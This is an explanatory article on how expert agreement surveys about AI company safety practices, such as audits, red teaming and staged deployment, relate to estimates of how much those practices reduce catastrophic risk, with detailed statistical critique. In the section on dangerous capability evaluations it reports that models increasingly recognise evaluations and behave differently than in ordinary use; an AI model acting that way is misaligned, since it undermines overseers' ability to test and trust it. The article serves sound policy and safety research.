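# Expert agreement with AI safety practices and expert estimates of risk reduction

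## Two ways to ask experts about a safety practice

AI safety practices are steps a company takes to keep its AI systems from doing serious harm, such as testing a model before release, letting outsiders inspect it, or limiting who can use it. Companies, regulators and standards bodies have to choose among dozens of these practices with little direct evidence of how well each one works, so researchers have turned to experts. In some studies, experts say whether companies should adopt a practice. In others, they estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without safeguards. Both kinds of study report percentages, so their results are easy to confuse.

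### One practice, two questions

One safety practice is the third-party audit, in which people independent of an AI company examine its models. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put this statement to 51 experts: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." By "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the paper means AI that does at least as well as people at many different kinds of mental work. "AGI labs" are companies that aim to build such systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Deploying a model means using it inside the company or releasing it to customers.

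Each expert could answer "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "somewhat agree", "strongly agree" or "I don't know". The first five answers form a Likert scale, which is an ordered set of answers, usually with five steps. Researchers often number the steps so that they can take averages, and here the numbers ran from −2 to 2. A survey made up of statements rated this way is an agreement survey, and one expert's answer to one statement is an endorsement rating.

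Now put the same practice to the same experts in another form. Suppose the law requires every developer of a powerful model to commission a third-party audit before deploying it. How probable is it that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030? And how probable is it if no law requires the audit? An expert might answer 8% with the requirement and 10% without it. (Those two figures are only an illustration.)

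Experts asked how much a practice reduces the risk of catastrophe need to be told what counts as one, or each will have a different event in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI specialists for probabilities over a five-year period and told them that "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Respondents compared business as usual with a scenario in which governments and organisations make practical efforts to address AI risks in general. The survey did not ask about audits separately, but its question has the same form.

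An endorsement rating is a judgement about what ought to happen, and an expert giving one can weigh anything relevant, including safety, the cost of an audit, fairness to the public, and what other industries do. The 8% and the 10% are only beliefs about what would happen. An expert can therefore consistently oppose an audit requirement that she thinks would bring the probability down from 10% to 8%, perhaps because she expects the same money to do more good elsewhere. Another may think audits would barely change the probability but still strongly agree that labs should commission them, because she thinks they are cheap and that a company should not be the only judge of its own product.

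A probability question also has to specify an event, a deadline and two conditions to compare before an expert can give any numbers. The audit statement has no date, no definition of harm and no alternative scenario for comparison. Respondents knew the subject was risk, because Schuett and colleagues had defined safety and governance practices as policies, processes and structures "intended to reduce risk", but they were not asked to estimate the size of the reduction.

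### Why turn to experts

Researchers can measure the effects of many safety measures without asking experts for their opinions. To find out whether seat belts save lives, for example, they can compare deaths among belted and unbelted drivers in thousands of crashes. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% without audits and 1% with them. Audits would then halve the risk, which is a large benefit. But catastrophes would still be rare, averaging one every fifty years without audits and one every hundred years with them, so detecting the difference would take centuries of data from two otherwise similar worlds. AI technology would change long before then.

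The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, concludes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". It attributes this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which makes it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. The report also describes what it calls an evidence dilemma for policymakers. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Expert judgement is attractive in this situation mainly because it is available now.

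*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that British and American government institutes ran on models before release. The testers identified safety problems, and the developers then addressed them. This is good reason to think that outside scrutiny can find real faults. It doesn't show how many catastrophes the repairs prevented, if any, and anyone who wants a figure has to judge what would have happened without them.

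Some AI harms are easier to count than others. Cybercrime leaves records, and Saeri and colleagues note that such precedents can partly anchor an estimate. For other risks, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, they stress that there is no historical base rate, meaning no past frequency of the event to start from. Experts who answer questions about these risks reason from the same limited evidence as everyone else, but they know more about the technology and the institutions around it.

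### What the practices involve

Four practices will come up repeatedly, and they do rather different work.

Brundage and colleagues use "third-party audit" to mean a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified outside party. The auditor may verify a specific claim, such as that the company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. The auditor may also evaluate the company against a standard, such as a regulation or the company's own published safety policy. An audit can cover a single model or how a whole company makes decisions, so Schuett and colleagues had separate statements for model audits and governance audits.

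Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the top level, auditors would have enough access and evidence to rule out significant company deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible. An expert who endorses "third-party model audits" or estimates the effect of requiring them might have any of these levels in mind, unless the question specifies one.

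In red teaming, people or automated systems attack an AI system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A red team might look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Because the team can adapt its attacks to the system, it may find failures that a fixed test would miss. But Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the team has had little time or limited access.

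A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious damage, such as helping with a cyberattack. The examples in the 2023 survey were misuse potential, the ability to manipulate people, and power-seeking behaviour. The evaluation measures what the model can do, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on who gets the model, what they want, and which defences they meet. According to Bengio and colleagues, another problem is that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

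In a staged deployment, a company first releases a model for a few applications and a small number of users, then widens access as it becomes more confident that the model is safe.

Of these four, only staged deployment directly limits the public's exposure to a model. Audits, red teaming and capability evaluations produce information, which lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. If a red team finds that a model gives usable help with a weapon and the company releases it unchanged, the risk stays the same even though the red team did its job. Experts estimating how much such a practice reduces risk therefore have to guess how executives and regulators will act, as well as how good the test is. Experts rating whether they endorse the practice don't have to make that guess explicitly, though careful ones may well do so.

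### The terms for probability answers

In the audit example, the 10% is the baseline, the estimated probability of the harm if nobody adopts the measure. The baseline leaves out only that measure, here the legal requirement, so companies would still test their models and some would commission audits voluntarily.

Both the 8% and the 10% are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The usual notation has a vertical bar that stands for "given", so that the expert's two answers are

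P(catastrophe by 2030 | audit requirement) = 8%

P(catastrophe by 2030 | no audit requirement) = 10%

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper about structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, uses the same notation. In it, P(C|E) is the probability that a claim C holds given the evidence E. One of its sample claims is that a developer will take a system offline within a day if the overall case for its safety fails. To assign a probability to this claim, an assessor has to forecast whether executives would follow their own emergency protocol when doing so costs them money.

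The risk shift is the change in an expert's probability when a measure comes into force. It is given in percentage points (pp), which people often confuse with per cent. A fall from 10% to 8% is a fall of 2 pp, but it is also a fall of 20%. From a baseline of 50%, the same 2 pp would be a fall of only 4%. A headline that a safeguard "cuts risk by 20%" is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline.

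Many researchers collect the answers through a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Each expert answers alone, then sees the other participants' anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and, between rounds, showed participants charts of the group's numbers and the written explanations. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from influencing the others through their reputation. Sharing reasons helps separate real disagreement from different readings of a definition. Researchers can use a Delphi study for either type of question, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the experts gave recommendations or forecasts.

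The main alternative to asking specialists is asking superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling two dozen AI risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They acknowledge that their respondents had no track record of accurate prediction and may be less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. But a superforecaster's past accuracy on elections or oil prices doesn't guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent.

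Schuett and colleagues report that 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with the audit statement. That figure is the share of experts who agreed, not how sure they were that audits prevent catastrophe or how much of the danger audits remove. Agreement could be 98% whether the experts expected audits to change the risk by 5 percentage points or by 0.05. Still, near-unanimity among people who have studied these systems probably carries some information about safety. What can we learn from it about how much a practice lowers risk?

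## What the agreement surveys asked and found

The 98% figure for audits comes from a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Later agreement surveys about AI companies followed its pattern. How much we can learn from the figure depends on who answered, what the statements were, and how the researchers turned the answers into percentages and averages.

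### Who answered, and how

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 replied. They first chose sectors (AI labs, academia, civil society and a mixed category), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation. They also added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by people's publications and roles.

The researchers used a purposive sample, picking respondents for their expertise instead of at random. The 98% therefore describes the people who answered, and has no margin of error as an estimate for all experts. That may be good enough in a small field, since the invitation list included many of its leading figures. But the researchers concede that the list was probably biased towards people they knew, and that the experts who replied may differ from those who didn't.

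Twenty-five respondents worked at AI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or non-profits, with some belonging to more than one group. Thirty-three agreed to be named. Of those, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI. The other 18 respondents stayed anonymous, so the full balance between companies is unknown, but much of what the survey reports about "AGI labs" may be the opinion of people at Google DeepMind.

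Respondents read a few definitions and then rated fifty statements about what AGI labs should do. The researchers drew the statements from labs' existing practices, labs' stated plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues, so someone had already judged most of these practices worth doing. Thirty statements were compulsory, and between 36 and 39 people answered each of the twenty optional ones.

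The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows about 13 seconds per statement for someone who rated all fifty and 22 seconds for someone who rated only the compulsory thirty. The actual time per statement was shorter, because the 11 minutes also covered the definitions and some questions about the respondent. Thirteen seconds is roughly how long it takes to read one of the longer statements aloud. Many of these experts had worked on the subject for years and probably had opinions ready. A quick rating can record those opinions, but the respondents had no time to work out how an audit requirement would change the probability of a catastrophe.

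The researchers also held a one-hour online workshop on 5 May, three days before the survey closed, and invited the same 92 people. The 21 who came discussed how labs might create and implement safety practices, and the organisers reminded them to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have answered after hearing their colleagues' views. The published results do not separate earlier answers from later ones.

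### What the respondents endorsed

On average across the fifty statements, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed. The mean score was 1.39 on the scale from −2 to 2, a bit less than halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings, a total that includes "I don't know" answers. The table gives Schuett and colleagues' results for nine of the practices.

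| Practice | Strongly agree | Agree (total) | Disagree (total) | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 92.2% | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 86.3% | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 84.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 82.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Third-party governance audits | 45.9% | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
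| Staged deployment | 49.0% | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 1.33 |
| Enterprise risk management | 27.5% | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| Not deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 21.6% | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 10.5% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

Seven practices reached 98% agreement. Besides the four in the table, these were safety restrictions on deployed models, monitoring how people use them, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. With 51 respondents, 98% means that all but one agreed. The remaining respondent, who may not have been the same person each time, somewhat disagreed with audits, strongly disagreed with red teaming, was neutral about risk assessments, and answered "I don't know" about capability evaluations. Each respondent accounts for about 2 percentage points, so the difference between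 98% and 96% is not meaningful.

Staged deployment scored noticeably lower, at 1.3, below audits, red teaming and capability evaluations. Nearly everyone agreed with it, but almost half of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Schuett and colleagues suspect that their statement was too general, because the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. They didn't ask respondents for reasons, so this is a guess.

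Notifying other labs scored lowest, at 0.4, and was the only practice without majority support. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. The statement with the most opposition was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist. Six of 37 people (16.2%) disagreed with it.

Enterprise risk management, a general framework for handling all of an organisation's risks together, had the most "I don't know" answers, at 25.5%. The researchers concluded that they should have explained it better, because many respondents didn't know what it was. "I don't know" answers count in the percentages but not in the means, so a practice can have a low agreement percentage because it is unfamiliar, even if most people who know it agree with it. Twenty-nine of the 51 respondents (57%) agreed with enterprise risk management, but they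 made up 76% of the 38 who gave an opinion. The mean of 1.00 is based only on those 38.

At the end of the survey, respondents could name practices it had missed, and they suggested another fifty, including protecting whistleblowers, publicly predicting how often harmful incidents will happen, and capping the size of models. Only two suggestions came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, which commits a lab to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Because the suggestions overlapped so little, the original fifty statements can't be close to a complete list, and a practice's absence from the results doesn't indicate how much support it has.

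### Did lab staff agree more than others?

The researchers reported that AI lab staff agreed with the practices more than academics or civil society did, even though lab staff would have to carry them out and bear much of the cost. Mean agreement scores were 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and the researchers described the differences between lab staff and each of the other groups as statistically significant. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in their June 2023 summary, *New Survey*, that the experts closest to the technology seemed to show the highest average agreement.

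This result is not very reliable. Schuett and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which takes every possible pair made up of one score from each group and counts how often the first group's score is higher, with a tie counting as half. This count, called U, can't be larger than the number of pairs. If each person had contributed one average score, the 25 lab staff and 13 academics would make 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, but the reported U is 325,295.

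The researchers must therefore have pooled individual ratings, up to 50 from each person. That gives up to 1,250 ratings from lab staff and 650 from academics, or at most 812,500 pairs, so a U of 325,295 is possible. But the test assumes that the scores are independent, and ratings from one person are not. Someone who readily ticks "strongly agree" will do so repeatedly, so her 45 answers are much weaker evidence about lab staff than single answers from 45 people.

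A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much less. If each person gives m ratings, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 25 lab staff gave 45 ratings each, for a total of 1,125, and ρ was 0.2. (This value is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't report the correlation.) The divisor is then 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8, so the 1,125 ratings carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would carry only as much information as 25, one for each person. Treating all 1,125 as independent makes the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ) far too small. The gap between 1.54 and 1.16 might still be statistically significant in a test that accounted for the repeated answers, but the paper doesn't report one.

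The gap itself is also doubtful. The paper's appendix gives each sector's mean for each of the fifty statements. Averaging those gives about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so lab staff and academics agree at about the same level. The academic figures could differ from the main text because some people belonged to several sectors and the appendix counts 11 academics instead of 13. But the lab group has 25 members in both places, and its mean is still 1.42 by this calculation instead of the reported 1.54. The reported U for lab staff and civil society is 1,106,715, but groups of 25 and 13 could produce only 812,500 pairs even with all their ratings pooled, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

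All three groups seem to have supported the list about equally. This is useful to know because lab staff might have objected to fifty new obligations, but it doesn't support the claim that being closer to the technology makes people more favourable.

Differences on individual practices may be more informative than the overall averages. These are Schuett and colleagues' mean scores by sector for six practices.

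| Practice | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Giving independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
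| Letting researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The groups agreed almost exactly on audits. Lab staff were less supportive than the others of pausing and of reporting to the state, and more supportive of letting other researchers look at their models. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers tested fifty statements and rightly corrected for the number of tests, but with groups this small only a very large difference could have reached significance. They warn that significance tests can be "capricious" at this sample size. They also used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of like-minded respondents and found none that were clearly separate, which may again be due to the small sample. The differences in the table are therefore better treated as hypotheses than as findings, though a later survey lends some support to one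 of them.

### The survey on thresholds

That later survey is much larger and covers a narrower subject. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about several kinds of threshold. A threshold is a point fixed in advance beyond which a company has to take additional safety measures. A training compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and which safeguards are in place, while a red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm.

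The researchers invited 379 experts. Of these, 268 belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The other 111 were AI researchers from outside that network, at universities, non-profits and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 people took part and 116 finished. They rated 98 statements, all optional, on the same scale as in 2023 and could add comments to explain their answers. About 160 people rated the first statements, but only about 113 rated the last ones, so the later results come mostly from people who finished the survey. A separate public consultation collected free-text comments from 45 people.

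Respondents agreed most strongly that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors (1.56), followed by the statements that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies should examine an AI system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They also agreed that thresholds should be kept up to date (1.47) and be enforceable by government authorities (1.46). Support for outside checks was strong in both surveys, although the 2024 respondents came from a wider range of countries and professions.

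Unlike the 2023 list, this one contained statements that compete with each other. On the question of who should set thresholds, respondents rated five separate answers:

- AI companies alone: −1.43
- companies alone for now, but eventually governments: −1.03
- governments alone: −0.42
- governments and companies together: −0.03
- panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others: 1.08

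Nobody could consistently agree with all five, and the means range over more than half of the scale. In 2023, all fifty means were positive. The experts must have agreed partly because every statement proposed another precaution and none ruled out any other. The abstract wording also contributed, and the researchers mention it as a likely cause.

Experts were most divided on whether some thresholds should depend on training compute. That statement had the widest spread of answers of all 98 statements and a mean of only 0.28. Supporters pointed out that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can check it. Critics objected that developers can get around a compute limit and that it soon goes out of date as training methods become more efficient. Both sides could accept that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (mean 1.20). Experts also did not agree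 on how many tiers of thresholds there should be, and many answered "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know" to those statements.

Several statements dealt with estimating risk, so the answers bear directly on the probability questions asked in other studies. The experts agreed that there should be risk thresholds (mean 1.07), which require somebody to estimate the probability of harm. They agreed more strongly that reliable methods for making such estimates are lacking (1.23) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). The mean was exactly 0.00 for the statement that exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block deployment. A mean of zero can come from an indifferent group or an evenly split one, which is one reason to look at the full spread of answers as well as the average.

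Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants raised this doubt in their comments. A few disliked the format because the fixed answers made it hard to reject the assumptions behind a statement.

The researchers compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else. They didn't report lab staff separately, and the private sector also includes people such as consultants and the staff of other technology firms. Private-sector respondents gave a score of 0.50 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body, such as the EU's AI Office, if a model exceeds a capability threshold. The others gave it 1.33. Using training compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny scored −0.17 among private-sector respondents and 0.79 among the others.

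These comparisons are more reliable than the overall sector test of 2023 because each person contributed only one rating to each, so repeated answers are not a problem. With 98 statements, about five differences would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, but the gaps on notification and compute are each more than three times their standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The notification result also resembles the 2023 survey, in which lab staff gave 0.55 to notifying a state actor before deployment and everyone else gave 1.23. Although the two surveys used different samples and somewhat different questions, people in industry accepted duties to tell the authorities in both, but with less enthusiasm than people outside industry.

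### Surveys since then

Other surveys of AI specialists have included people from industry but asked about different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. It focused on their beliefs about AI risk, their familiarity with safety research, and which arguments change their minds, not on lab practices.

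In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated areas of technical research for importance and for tractability, meaning how feasible it is to make progress. About half were academics, and most of the rest came from industry or non-profits. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise score" for each area. Because the ratings are separate, an expert can mark an area as important but hopeless, which a single agreement score would hide. The ratings can help a funder choose research projects, but they don't show which practices companies should adopt. Only 7% of the respondents who described their background gave policy or governance as their main field.

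Companies have not fully adopted the practices that experts endorsed in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, the leading developers have published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lack "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Independent audits are not standard in these frameworks, even though experts, including those at the labs, almost unanimously supported audits.

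*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) recommended a new survey asking AI experts in the United States and China what they believe the risks are and which methods against each risk are most promising. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. That would be a very different outcome from 2023, but the question is also harder. Experts would have to say which methods work best against a particular danger, whereas in 2023 they could endorse them all.

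## What an agreement rating reveals about risk reduction

An expert's agreement with a practice probably depends partly on how much she thinks it would reduce risk. But other things affect her answer too, and a reader who sees only "strongly agree" can't tell how much each contributed.

### A simple model of an endorsement

Suppose that a respondent agrees with a statement when

v × r − c + o > t

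Here r is the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that she expects from the practice. It is the risk shift with its sign reversed, so a fall from 10% to 8% gives an r of 2. If she expects the practice to raise the risk, r is negative. The value she places on each percentage point of reduction is v, which depends mainly on how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be.

The cost a respondent perceives, c, includes money, delay and lost opportunities, and it may depend on who else adopts the practice. One obstacle raised at Schuett and colleagues' 2023 workshop was that labs might give up profits for safety only if other labs did the same. The survey's statements are about what "AGI labs" in general should do, so a respondent could agree with a statement and still advise a single lab against being the first to adopt the practice.

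All other reasons, including fairness, transparency and professional norms, go into o. These reasons can also count against a practice, for example if she distrusts the government that would receive the reports.

Finally, t is her personal threshold, the total above which she says she agrees. Some people tick "strongly agree" for anything sensible, while others save it for the few things they support most strongly. A five-point scale needs four such thresholds, but two are enough for an example. Let v be 10 points per percentage point, and suppose that she somewhat agrees above a total of 2 and strongly agrees above 5. All the numbers in the table are invented.

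| Practice | r (pp) | v × r | c | o | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the company's safety policy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Strongly agree |
| Commission an audit with full access to the company | 5 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 | Strongly agree |
| Wait a year before every release | 5 | 50 | 48 | 1 | 3 | Somewhat agree |

She expects the audit to reduce risk fifty times as much as the published summary, yet she gives both the same rating. She also rates the summary higher than the year's wait, although she expects the wait to reduce risk fifty times as much. Her answers are reasonable because the statements are about what companies should do, and the wait is expensive while the summary costs almost nothing.

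Could a reader work backwards from the answer to r? Rearranging the formula gives

r > (t + c − o) / v

For the audit, "strongly agree" implies that r is greater than (5 + 20 − 5) / 10, or 2 percentage points. For the summary, the same answer implies only that r is greater than −0.05, so she would have strongly agreed even if she had expected the summary to increase risk very slightly. An endorsement therefore sets a minimum for the expected risk reduction, but calculating that minimum requires v, c, o and t, none of which the agreement surveys measured.

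The survey's fifty statements covered practices that would place very different burdens on a lab. Publishing an explanation of how the lab makes important decisions takes a few days of work, while pausing the development of a model could make a company lose its position in the market. The best case for reading the ratings as a ranking of effectiveness assumes that these burdens, and any other reasons for or against a practice, affected every rating about equally. A respondent's overall support for each practice would then at least rank the practices by expected risk reduction. This assumption may be partly true, since the survey told respondents that the practices were meant to reduce risk, and they may have thought about little else.

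Some evidence from outside the expert surveys suggests the other reasons can be strong. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) covers six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about future AI catastrophes. This is weak evidence about specialists, because Engagious was testing how an audience responded to messages about AI. The unworried respondents may also have expected the policies to prevent smaller harms. Still, their support can't have come from believing the policies would prevent a catastrophe they weren't worried about.

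### Crowding at the top of the scale

In the table, totals of 6.5 and 35 both become "strongly agree" because the scale has no higher answer. When most answers are at the top like this, the scale no longer distinguishes between the items. This is called a ceiling effect.

The 2023 results show a ceiling effect. On 11 of the 50 practices, at least three-quarters of the respondents chose "strongly agree". The scores of all 51 respondents add up to 97 for risk assessments before deployment, which had the highest mean, and 90 for red teaming, which came fifth. If seven people had answered "strongly agree" instead of "somewhat agree" on red teaming, the two practices would have tied. That gap is too small to show which practice the experts think does more good.

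Crowding also makes the averages look precise. The standard error, which measures how much a mean would vary between random samples, was 0.07 for third-party model audits and 0.20 for not deploying models much more capable than existing ones. It was smaller for audits because nearly everyone gave the same answer, but those respondents may have expected audits to reduce risk by different amounts.

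The means have another limitation, which would remain even if the answers were well spread out. The five answers have an order, but nobody knows the distances between them. Going from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" may be a bigger or smaller change of mind than going from "neither" to "somewhat agree". The numbers from −2 to 2 treat all the steps as equal only by convention.

The convention can determine which practice ranks higher. Below are the answers to two statements that all 51 respondents rated in the 2023 survey.

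| Answer | Staged deployment | No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 25 | 29 |
| Somewhat agree | 22 | 14 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree | 0 | 6 |
| Strongly disagree | 2 | 1 |

With the usual scoring, in which "strongly agree" counts as 2, staged deployment has a higher mean than the statement on open-sourcing (publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it), 1.33 against 1.25. If "strongly agree" counts as 4 instead, on the grounds that strong support is worth much more than mild support, the statement on open-sourcing has the higher mean, 2.39 against 2.31. With a value of 3 they tie. All three scorings keep the answers in the same order, and no fact about the respondents makes 2 the correct value.

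Some comparisons don't depend on how the answers are numbered. Audits had at least as much support as staged deployment at every point on the scale, with more people strongly agreeing, more agreeing at all, and fewer disagreeing. Audits therefore have the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the answers in order. This shows only that support for audits was stronger.

Ratios of mean ratings are never safe to interpret, because they depend on how the answers are numbered. The mean was 1.80 for audits and 0.90 for notifying a state actor before deployment, so the first is twice the second. If the same answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the means become 4.80 and 3.90, and the first is only 23% higher. This doesn't show that experts supported audits twice as much, and neither ratio measures how much either practice would lower the risk.

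A confidence interval for an agreement rating describes uncertainty about the share of experts who agree with a practice, not about how much the practice reduces risk. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should commission audits, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 89.7% to 99.7%. This interval is only nominal because the sample was purposive, and even with a random sample it would describe only the share of all experts who agree. With 10,000 respondents and the same 98% agreement, the interval would narrow to between 97.7% and 98.3%, but we still wouldn't know how much audits reduce risk.

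### Statements with no "how" or "when"

The model assumes that respondents know which practice they are rating, but in the 2023 survey they often had to decide for themselves what the practice involved. For example, the statement on third-party model audits leaves out how long an audit lasts, what the auditors may see, and what happens if they find a problem.

Three experts could all strongly agree with that statement while picturing different audits. One pictures two weeks of testing through the same interface that customers use, and expects it to reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Another pictures several months of testing inside the company, and expects a reduction of 1 point. The third assumes that the auditor can block the release, and expects a reduction of 4 points. If a legislature then requires the two-week version and cites their unanimous support, it is requiring something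 that two of the three never endorsed.

Many of the statements contain a word that makes them hard to reject: labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. An expert who thinks a pause would be an overreaction to nearly every capability anyone has proposed can still agree with the last statement, because she can say those capabilities are not sufficiently dangerous. In the model, the word "sufficiently" guarantees a large r, whatever the respondent believes about actual AI systems.

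The survey statements also gave no timeframe. Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now or within two years, and others as meaning in three to five years or as AGI approaches. An expert who wanted audits immediately and one who thought they could wait until 2028 would both have agreed with the statement.

The researchers chose this abstract style deliberately, although they suspect that it raised the level of agreement. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find practices with broad support, which others could then work out in detail and turn into standards and eventually law. A general statement suits this aim because its rejection would show that there was little point in drafting detailed clauses. If experts reject a detailed proposal, it may be unclear whether they object to audits or to a particular clause.

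It would also have been hard to be more specific in 2023. The obstacles raised at the workshop included a lack of criteria for judging model audits and capability evaluations. Without agreement on what makes a good audit, the researchers would have had to invent a definition, and respondents might have ended up rating that definition.

This defence works for the researchers' intended use, and they say that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice are still open. But it doesn't justify using the 98% as evidence of effectiveness, because a practice has to be specific before it has an effect of any particular size.

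### The Unjournal evaluations

Two outside evaluators reviewed the survey for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Both rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* by Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who organised the reviews. The summary discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

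The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented in the survey's sample. The evaluator was particularly concerned that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The true share was 49% (25 of 51). The survey paper's table gives 43.9% because it divides by the 57 sector answers, and some people gave more than one. Working at a lab doesn't make someone safety-minded, so a better reason for concern is that the researchers looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, who have usually chosen that work because they think the risks are serious. The researchers suggest that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Those experts might be less worried about AI, but they would know more about how audits and risk assessments work in practice.

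The second evaluator criticised the selection of statements. The researchers took some of them from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab staff may have been endorsing their own labs' practices. All three of the leading labs already used red teaming, for example, and OpenAI had announced that it would commission audits. It is easier for a lab to agree with a practice it has already paid for, because little further cost remains. However, if this had seriously distorted the results, lab staff should have agreed more than everyone else, and the averages for individual statements suggest that they agreed about as much as academics did. The selection probably raised agreement among all the groups, since a practice that several labs have adopted is unlikely to seem extreme to anyone. The evaluator suggested that the researchers publish their criteria for including a statement, so that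 readers could judge the selection for themselves.

The first evaluator also argued that the survey mostly measured agreement in principle. Would respondents still support red teaming or audits if these significantly delayed product releases? The statements don't mention delay, so respondents had to choose their own value for c, and those who didn't think about delay effectively used zero. I don't think we can estimate the size of this effect from the published results. A follow-up survey could do so by giving different respondents the same statement with a delay of one month, three months or a year, and measuring how much support falls as the delay grows.

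The paper says its findings suggest that labs need to improve their risk management, but an evaluator couldn't see how the results support this. The objection seems only partly right. The survey asked what labs should do, so it can't show by itself that they fall short. But the researchers had also looked at public information and found no sign that the labs had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Together with the experts' support for these arrangements, this suggests that the labs do fall short.

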